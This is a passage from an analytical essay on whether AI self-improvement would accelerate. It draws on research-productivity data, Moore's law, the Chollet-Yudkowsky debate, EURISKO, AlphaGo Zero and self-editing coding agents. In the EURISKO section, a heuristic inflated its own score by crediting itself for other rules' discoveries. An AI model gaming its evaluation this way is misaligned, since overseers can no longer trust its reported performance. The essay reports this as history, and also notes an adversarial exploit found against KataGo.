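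In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that chip research grew by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. They treat chip density as growing at a constant 35% a year, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Other ways of choosing and weighting the companies give factors from 8 to 26. Using Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

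The other fields show the same pattern, and several are much worse. The last column of the table gives the returns to research, *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

| Output | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.14 |
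| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.15 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.3 |

The crop rows count only research on seeds, and the heart disease row measures research effort by the number of published clinical trials. Exceptions include cotton, where research productivity rose slightly if research on crop protection is included, and cancer, where it rose until the mid-1980s before falling. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006.

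Bloom and his co-authors included the whole economy because new fields might make up for existing ones getting harder, as when electricity followed steam. They found that new fields have not been enough to keep research productivity from falling across the economy. It has halved about every 13 years, so the United States has had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

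Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the baseline. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times denser, and sees no reason why the next doubling, which adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, should take no more people than the first. Measured by the number of components added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection doesn't invalidate their measurements, but whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one counts them.

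### Why both sides can use these numbers

Near the end of the working paper, Bloom and colleagues fit a simple equation to their results. With *A* as the level of technology and *S* as the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

The constant *α* sets the general pace, and *β* measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so *β* is 7/35, or 0.2.

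The equation can be used to estimate how much rising research effort contributed. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then by 2014 density would have risen about 1,000-fold instead of more than three million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. A graph of density alone doesn't show this effect, because the number of researchers grew at just the rate needed to keep the line straight.

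Sceptics about takeoff often cite the 18-fold increase because it suggests that a self-improving AI would also find each step harder than the last. But the size of the improvement matters too. Solving the equation for *A* shows that *r* is 1/β, which is 5 for chips, so each doubling of cumulative chip research produced five doublings of density.

If chips did the research, the number of researchers would rise in proportion to *A*. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(1−β), so the exponent *b* in the general growth equation would be 1 − β, or 0.8. Each doubling would take only 57% as long as the one before, even though ideas would keep getting harder to find. For the whole economy, *β* is 3.4, so each doubling would take about five times as long as the last. The same study therefore includes one field where growth in a closed loop would accelerate and several where it would slow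 down.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also uses a figure of about five for computing power per dollar to argue that AI could speed up chip design. Forethought gives a 65% chance that a fully automated chip research loop would accelerate by itself. It expects lower returns if only the thinking speeds up, because past progress also used more equipment. New designs also take many months to reach factories and then customers.

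I would be unwise to treat five as a constant of nature.

The estimate attributes all the progress to company research, although some came from physics research done elsewhere and from experience gained in factories. It is also based on decades when smaller transistors brought several benefits at once, some of which have since ended.

### What stopped, and what kept growing

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out why smaller transistors were also faster and cooler. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly:

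power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Under Dennard scaling, when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fall by 30%, and each transistor can switch about 40% faster. Power per transistor halves, so the chip can hold twice as many transistors and run faster without getting hotter.

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. But at low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, and eventually the leakage cancels the power saved. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Moore's law* dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s. With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% for the same gain in speed as before would double the heat from each square millimetre.

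Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stalled as a result. It had risen about 5,000-fold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and the fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Intel had expected that design to reach 10 gigahertz. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz.

Transistor density kept rising, but more slowly. Intel's 10-nanometre process, planned for 2016, reached volume production in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. By TSMC's figures, the new process fits about 15% more transistors into a given area than the previous one. At the old rate of 35% a year, that gain took about five months. Chip plants also became more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* cites "Rock's law", under which the cost of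 building a plant doubles about every four years.

Computing power continued to grow because designers changed what they did with the transistors. They put several processors on one chip, and then thousands of simple ones on graphics chips. Graphics chips suit neural networks, whose main operation, multiplying large tables of numbers, splits easily into parts that can run at the same time. Designers also added circuits for that operation and represented each number with fewer digits.

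Manufacturers also used more silicon. The transistor count of Nvidia's main AI processor rose from 80 billion in 2022 to 208 billion in 2024, mostly because the later product joins two chips in one package. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion. The number of transistors per product still doubles about every two years, but this no longer means that transistors are shrinking at that pace.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that effective training compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, was doubling about every three months. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and improving the software, rather than from better chips.

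Whether chips have met a limit depends on the measure. Clock speed levelled off after about 12 doublings, while transistors per product have doubled about 27 times since 1971 and are still increasing. Forethought estimates that chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold with current methods, and about a millionfold before chips approach a basic physical limit on energy efficiency. A sceptic who includes chips in the base rate of systems that slowed down should say which measure slowed and how far it had risen first.

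### Does time or production drive progress?

Moore's law, in its general form, says that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because people learn by making things:

Moore: cost = B · e^(−m·time)

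Wright: cost = B · (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here *B*, *m* and *w* are constants that differ between technologies. The two rules agree whenever production grows exponentially. If production doubles every three years, a 10% annual fall in cost is the same as a 27% fall per doubling. If production then slows to one doubling every six years, Moore's law still predicts a fall of 10% a year, while Wright's law predicts about 5%.

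Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past date, they fitted each rule to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. A rule that combined the two fitted the past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it from the comparison.

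The square root of the logarithmic forecast error rose steadily, by about 2.5% for each additional year ahead. For solar electricity, with data ending in 2009, the forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with a trend. Each year's cost changes by the average amount plus a shock, and the shocks have lasting effects. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, the squared error grows roughly in proportion to:

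τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulating shocks, and the second from small errors in the estimated trend, which matter more the further the trend is extended. With five years of data, a typical 20-year forecast error is about nine times a one-year error. This formula matched how errors grew across more than 6,000 forecasts, although the errors were larger overall than independent shocks would produce. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

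These results support extrapolating from past trends, but the sample was selective. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The tests therefore show how well trends continue in technologies known to be improving, but provide less evidence about how often a new technology will improve at all.

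These results also don't establish what causes the progress. Nagy and colleagues found that the rule based on time and the rule based on cumulative production performed alike because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Their predictions would differ if production suddenly sped up or slowed down, but the record contains few such cases. Automated research would be one. The rule based on time predicts no acceleration from it because the rule doesn't include research effort, and its forecasts have done well only over a period when effort was growing steadily.

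### A forecast that became a schedule

Moore's law was steady partly by design. Chipmaking needs hundreds of suppliers, and a company that develops a finer printing machine gains little if the matching chemicals arrive three years later. From the 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require and when. Mollick describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies adopted the law's predictions as production goals and then met them. Intel's *Press Kit* likewise calls the law an extrapolation that guided the industry.

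This fits the finding about research effort. If companies aim for a doubling every two years and spend whatever it takes, the pace stays constant while spending rises as further progress gets harder. The target may also have slowed progress at times, since a company had less reason to get far ahead of its suppliers.

An industry can meet a target only if physics allows it. Aircraft makers could have published a roadmap for doubling the speed of airliners every two years, but they would have missed it. Intel's plans for clock speed failed in the same way. Several mechanisms, and an industry that wanted the trend to continue, sustained Moore's law. It was a trend rather than a law in the strict sense, because it did not hold when those conditions changed.

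### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that Moore's law is part of a much longer trend. In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil traced computing power per dollar back to about 1900, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, and as it approaches its ceiling, pressure builds to find a replacement, so the trend continues. The growth rate also rises, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Kurzweil concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

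The long record gives this some support. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. One of those studies, by the economist William Nordhaus, found a sharp break around the Second World War, when electronics arrived. A smooth acceleration can be hard to distinguish from a single jump, as with the history of world output.

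Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that such "laws" can stop holding, and that understanding intelligence gets harder as researchers learn more, an effect they called the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design is simpler than it looks, because the genome holds a limited amount of design information and much of the brain's structure is repetitive.

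Kurzweil's smooth curve spans five technologies and so includes only four replacements, which is less evidence than the curve suggests. He also chose this sequence of technologies knowing that it had survived. In 1960, someone could have drawn a similar curve for the speed of travel, from horses to trains, propeller planes and jets, shortly before airliner speeds levelled off. The pressure to find a replacement was strong in aviation too. Whether a replacement exists depends on physics and engineering, which the curve does not describe.

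## Science as a self-improving system

Kurzweil expected new technologies to replace old ones soon enough for overall progress to keep accelerating. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thought recent scientific progress had been roughly linear. His 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, argued that a self-improving AI would do no better. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works on the risks of advanced AI.

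### Chollet's argument

Chollet first claims that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A brain learns to solve the problems that come with its body, upbringing and culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long, and says that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He concludes that improving only the brain achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt does little for a factory if the other machines don't speed up.

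Chollet next argues that most human intelligence sits outside people's heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No single person could build a superhuman AI, though civilisation as a whole might, and he infers that a single AI could not build a better AI alone either. It would join civilisation's effort to improve its own tools, which has gone on for thousands of years. In his view, better brains would not change that process much, because brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

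Chollet argues that self-reinforcing loops are common and don't explode. Robots help to make better robots, empires use their armies to win the resources for larger ones, and investors reinvest their gains. But when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. Returns diminish, and growth provokes counter-reactions, as when an empire's neighbours unite against it. He concludes that progress in these systems is linear or S-shaped.

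François Chollet considers science possibly the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he described it as a system that consumes exponentially more resources and produces linear progress. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous 50 years, and that mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries. Later researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly, need more expensive equipment and spend more time keeping up with one another's work.

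Chollet added in the interview that spending on science may adjust to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. This weakens his case, because if funders aim for a steady pace, as chipmakers did under Moore's law, the linear trend partly reflects their target and is weaker evidence of what science could do with more effort.

Chollet had put the argument into numbers five years earlier in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), which imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with equal amounts of effort available, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries remaining. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet took this as an exponential decline and applied it to an AI that rewrites itself. He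 argued that each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but the discoveries shrink by a constant factor, so they add up to a finite total and progress slows toward zero.

The second researcher scored 61% less than the first, but the third scored only 21% less than the second, so the scores don't fit an exponential decline. They fit well with a rule in which total importance grows with the square root of total effort, which predicts scores of 816, 338 and 259 in Chollet's set-up. The returns to research, *r*, are then one half. Under that rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate, until researchers have spent about a third of the effort the whole field can absorb. Over that stretch, an AI whose research effort grew in proportion to its accumulated discoveries would make linear progress. The early stall comes from assuming a constant factor, which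 the simulation doesn't support. Chollet acknowledged having no data and told readers to treat the model as something from a random blog.

### What counts of papers measure

Chollet's historical claim does not depend on that model, and people were trying to measure the growth of science long before he made it. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted the papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* and found almost perfectly exponential growth between the world wars, with a doubling time of ten or eleven years. He also counted papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Their number doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 to 1880, and then growth became linear. He suggested that the field had fallen behind the research front and stopped attracting extra workers.

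De Solla Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, proposed that old papers lead to new ones. The average paper received about one citation a year, and it took about 12 citations to make a new paper. Every 12 existing papers therefore produced one more each year, a growth rate of about 8%. The literature had grown almost a millionfold in 300 years.

Price expected the growth of science to slow and eventually end. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, he calculated that another hundredfold increase in scientists' share of the population would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. By 1965 he thought that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950, and would virtually break down within 30 to 45 years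 of that date.

World publication totals have not reached a ceiling. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four publication databases reaching back to the 17th century. The cumulative number of publications grew by about 2.9% a year until the early 19th century, 5.6% until 1881, 3.8% until 1952 and 5.1% since then. At the latest rate, the total doubles every 14 years. A single exponential fitted the full data better than a logistic curve, although the logistic did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences alone. A sequence of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either. The rates rose and fell with industrialisation, depressions and wars, and show no steady acceleration.

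*Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) concludes that Price "has been proved wrong" because the number of papers published each year tripled between 2000 and 2021. That is a little harsh, since the century he allowed for his prediction runs until 2063. In 1965 he also predicted that developing countries could keep the world total doubling at its usual rate while the richest countries slowed. China alone supplied 36% of the growth reported in the paper.

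These counts cannot settle the dispute with Chollet, however. Price himself treated them as a measure of activity and manpower, and warned that it is easier to make a measurement than to find out what one has measured. He also noticed that outstanding advances by individuals left no visible mark on the curve. The counts therefore cannot show whether breakthroughs are coming faster. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists which found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individuals publish no more than their predecessors did a century ago. The growth in papers therefore comes mostly from growth in the number of scientists, as Chollet says.

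### Weighing discoveries instead

Chollet's evidence on the output of science is a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect (1927 prize) and giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). They then calculated how often respondents preferred a discovery from each decade, as Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder*. Chollet describes the resulting graphs as very flat. The graphs stop at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by the time of the survey, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018).

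This survey comes closer to measuring importance, but it can't measure the rate of important discoveries. The Nobel committees give roughly the same number of prizes every year, however many discoveries deserve one. If science began to produce ten times as many prizeworthy results, most of them would go without a prize and never enter the survey. The comparisons also only rank discoveries, so a physicist who prefers the Compton effect hasn't said whether it is slightly more important or a hundred times more.

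In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues tried to avoid relying on opinion. They built citation networks from 213 million publications and calculated an index of how much structure the citations impose on the literature. The number of publications grew exponentially but the index grew almost linearly, which seems to support Chollet directly. The choice of index may explain much of that result. The index is the difference between two entropies, which are averages of logarithms, and the logarithm of any exponentially growing count grows linearly, as Price noted in 1965.

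As a check, Kang and colleagues looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no trend in how long each had waited for a proof. But waiting times don't measure the pace of mathematics either. If mathematicians proved twice as many conjectures a year, and those conjectures were as old as before, the average wait would stay the same. The list contains ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and 19 from the 2000s. These counts don't support a constant pace, though they aren't good evidence of acceleration either, because the researchers drew the list from Wikipedia and expert advice.

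Other researchers gauge whether a paper broke with earlier work by measuring how often later papers cite it without also citing its sources. *Below the Surface* (2026) treats a long decline in this measure as evidence that discovery has not kept up with output. Tijssen and colleagues point out that replications have found a much smaller decline, or none.

There is no agreed unit of scientific output, and whether progress looks linear depends on the unit chosen. Progress in chips, for example, is linear when measured in generations but exponential when measured in transistors.

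Self-improvement depends on how much each advance adds to the capacity for further research. If each doubling of all the research ever done yields one more major discovery, exponentially growing effort produces major discoveries at a steady rate, as Chollet describes. If machines do the research under the same assumption, progress speeds up when each major discovery more than doubles their research capacity. When it adds less, each doubling of capacity takes longer than the one before. Either outcome is possible even if Chollet is entirely right about the past century of physics.

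The argument for the opposite claim has the same gap. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, but argued in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) that science has been accelerating because it makes its own tools. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, and physicists now run simulations on them. This shows that a loop exists, which Chollet accepts, but not how strong it is.

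### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky first objects to the use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which averages over every conceivable world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. The real world has regularities, and some minds are better than others at finding them. Humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, even though evolution never prepared humans for it. He grants that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but this doesn't show that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, had just taught itself in three days, without studying human games, to play Go far better than any human.

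The modest achievements of very clever people do not set a limit either. All human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences among them are weak evidence about what a different design could do. Someone who judged only from the cleverest chimpanzees would have wrongly concluded that no primate could reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky's reply about civilisation is that large groups of people combine their thinking poorly. Garry Kasparov, for example, once beat thousands of chess players who chose their moves together online. Chollet's inference from one person to one AI is also weak because it assumes that an AI would contribute about as much as one more scientist, which is most of what he concludes. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI, so the fair comparison may be with a research community.

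Yudkowsky rejects the general claim about linear progress by pointing to world economic output, which has grown exponentially for long periods because people found ways around one bottleneck after another. This refutes the claim that no complex system can grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that a loop can sustain itself without more people, because population and research effort were also growing. Yudkowsky's earlier report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue. That is close to asking for the value of *r*, which can't be determined from growth in output alone.

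He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, and he blames human bureaucracies. His more important point, which he makes only briefly, is that brains don't grow to hold the expanding stock of knowledge, and every newborn has to start learning from nothing. Science has improved its instruments, libraries and computers and recruited far more people, but it has never improved the brains that do the research. Chollet cites longer training and narrower specialities as causes of the slowdown, and both are what one would expect when knowledge grows and the mind learning it doesn't. An AI, by contrast, could copy what it has learned into its successors.

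This is a good reason not to treat science as a full trial of recursive self-improvement, but it only removes a piece of evidence against an explosion and isn't evidence for one. Discoveries may also get harder for reasons unrelated to brains, in which case better researchers would still face the kind of decline in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured.

Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree most directly about how much human thinking holds research back. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. For that to happen, work other than thinking could make up only about 2% of research time today, assuming it took as long as before. A larger share would make the speedup smaller, as with chip design software. Yudkowsky expects faster thinkers to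 choose smaller experiments, which would help, but neither he nor Chollet gives a measurement of how much research time goes to work other than thinking.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is Go, where a program knows the rules exactly and can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result at almost no cost. Using Go to predict the pace of science assumes that waiting for results is a minor part of research, which Chollet denies. Yudkowsky also assumes that a unified AI would escape bureaucracy, but thousands of AI agents would have to coordinate too.

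### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him the night before the announcement whether such a proof was still several years off.

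People working on the problem were held up by a lack of the right ideas, not by waiting for a telescope or a clinical trial, so human thinking seems to have been the bottleneck, at least for this problem. The result also shows that an AI can contribute to research at the highest level, which many people doubted in 2017.

One result that settles a 167-year-old conjecture does not give a rate of progress. It adds one to a count of publications. On Kang's measure, it would raise the average time conjectures stay open and so make mathematics look slower. A panel of mathematicians would presumably rate it among the most important results of the century. To find out whether mathematics has sped up, someone would have to count results of comparable importance year by year, and keep the standard fixed as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

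They would also have to decide whether a proof that nobody understands counts in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". No human has read the whole proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had already urged colleagues to give less credit for producing proofs and more for digesting them. This looks like the pattern Chollet described, in which one part of a system improves and another becomes the bottleneck. Checking, however, stopped being a bottleneck, because it took a day for this proof and often takes months for a major one.

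Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a finished proof without an experiment. But a theorem about prime numbers doesn't by itself make the next model better at research. A new idea in AI development can, though researchers often have to pay for a training run and wait for it to finish before they know whether the idea works.

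## Programs that improve programs

A programmer can test a change to a program cheaply and often within minutes, which is rarely possible with a new idea in physics or medicine. People have therefore tried small versions of Good's loop since the 1970s, in which one program helps improve another, or itself. These precedents resemble AI research more closely than chips or science do, though they are far smaller.

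### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which changes to this code it tried and which results it pursued. AM started with sets and reached prime numbers, but then found little more of interest. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown blamed the fixed stock of heuristics, because AM could not discover powerful new ones for the fields it opened up.

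Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule led to something useful. Heuristics could also operate on other heuristics, so a rule for narrowing ideas that work only sometimes could narrow another rule, or itself. The new version competed with the old one for running time.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. It easily won the 1981 tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat had helped by sorting through the program's results between runs, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

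Lenat and Brown explained the difficulty by how often a small edit produces something worth keeping. In Lisp, a test of whether two lists are identical takes only a few symbols, and deleting one part turns it into a test of whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small edits to a heuristic almost always produced junk, because a useful rule took much more code. Lenat solved this problem by designing a new language in which small edits to rules made sense, but EURISKO couldn't do the same for the next problem. Lenat came to think that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand.

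Lenat also found a weakness in the scoring. One new heuristic had reached nearly the maximum worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. He eventually prevented the program from modifying part of its code.

People have cited EURISKO ever since, including in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, but nobody seems to have measured whether it found useful rules faster or slower as it ran. It therefore provides only anecdotal evidence for a base rate.

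### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate themselves. Suppose engineers write a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old one's, and the old compiler takes 100 minutes to translate it.

| Round | Program doing the translating | Minutes | Result |
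|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old compiler | 100 | New compiler, running slowly |
| 2 | New compiler, running slowly | 100 | New compiler, running fast |
| 3 | New compiler, running fast | 50 | Same as round 2 |
| 4 | New compiler, running fast | 50 | Same as round 2 |

A compiler that optimises code gains speed only once from compiling itself. Its output depends on the optimisations in its source code, not on how quickly it runs, so the faster compiler produces the same output sooner. Engineers use this fact to check for errors. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiles GCC three times and reports an error if the last two results differ.

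A small change to the example makes the gains continue. Suppose the compiler spends a fixed 100 minutes searching for better translations, and each doubling of the amount of search makes the output 3% faster. The compiler that runs twice as fast can search twice as much, so its successor runs 2.06 times as fast as the original. The next version runs 2.0626 times as fast, and later versions level off at about 2.0627. Every version improves the next one, but all these later rounds together add only about 3%. For speed to rise without limit in this example, doubling the search would have to at least double the speed of the output.

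A faster compiler also helps engineers write the next one, but only with part of the job, as with chip design software. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that compiler research, in which people supplied the ideas, doubled the speed of programs about every 18 years, or 4% a year.

### AlphaGo Zero

Compiling a compiler with itself a second time adds no new information, but each round of AlphaGo Zero's training did, because every game of Go it played had a winner.

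AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a Go position and produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of who was winning. A search used these to explore about 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The program played games against itself this way, and training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and who won each game. The improved network made the next search stronger. A new version replaced the current best only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against it.

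Google DeepMind measured the strength of its Go programs in Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player 10-to-1 odds of winning. AlphaGo Zero's longest training run began with random moves. In about three days it passed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which DeepMind rated at 3,739. It matched the next version, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858 after about 21 days, and reached 5,185 after 40 days and 29 million games. It therefore gained several thousand points in the first three days, about 62 points a day until day 21, and about 17 a day after that.

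By the Elo formula, the final version would beat the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol about 4,000 times for every loss. Playing strength levelled off far above that of the best human players.

Playing better did not give AlphaGo Zero more computers or a better way to learn. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learning algorithms in this line of work were designed by humans and stayed fixed. People could still improve them, and in 2019 David Wu's program KataGo cut the computation needed for comparable strength about fiftyfold, mostly through changes to the training method and the network. AlphaGo Zero's loop could not make such changes, so its progress flattened below the limit of what machines could do at Go, even with the same hardware.

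Self-play also left KataGo weak in positions that rarely came up in self-play, even though its average strength had risen far above human level. Researchers later trained an opponent to beat it, and that opponent won almost every game by building an unusual ring-shaped formation. A strong amateur learned the tactic and won 14 games out of 15.

### Agents that edit their own code

Today's AI agents consist of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that supplies its tools and memory and determines what the agent tries next. An agent that can program can edit its own harness. *What Improves, Who Drives It* uses "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes. A system may produce better and better agents while its improver stays the same.

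AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly improves products. Gemini models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluator stays fixed. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of Gemini's training, shortening the total training time by 1%. It thus helped train the models it relies on, but this feedback was weak. If every later model brought another 1% reduction, halving the training time would take 69 models.

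The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, because the agents it produces take over the editing. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system started with one coding agent, which could run commands and edit files. In each round it picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The system then tested the copy and added it to the archive if the copy could still edit code.

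A run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. The researchers also ran it on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and tried versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39% | 28% |
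| Always edits the best agent so far | 40% | 30% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, the system achieved 19 of its 30 points of improvement with the original agent doing all the editing, although that version's gains tapered off quickly. Letting the new agents edit added the other 11. The new agents also seem to have been better editors, since 51% of the agents produced by the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the editor never changed. This is evidence that the agents became better at improving agents as well as better at coding. But the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so luck may account for some of the difference.

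The language model stayed frozen, and some of the new code may have compensated for weaknesses specific to one model. The harness from the SWE-bench run raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. The harness from the Polyglot run, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

An agent's own score also turned out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so better programmers were not always better improvers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore evaluates an agent by its whole line of descent.

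### Testing the improver

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) reviewed self-improving systems and concluded that most loops level off quickly and that no deployed system had convincingly become better at improving itself.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) sets a stricter test, with two conditions for a gain to count as recursive. The old system must have helped to produce the new one, and the new one must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires this to happen again from each system to the next, under the same evaluator and the same way of counting work. A compiler that translates itself fails this test after one round, because the fast version can't make any further improvement.

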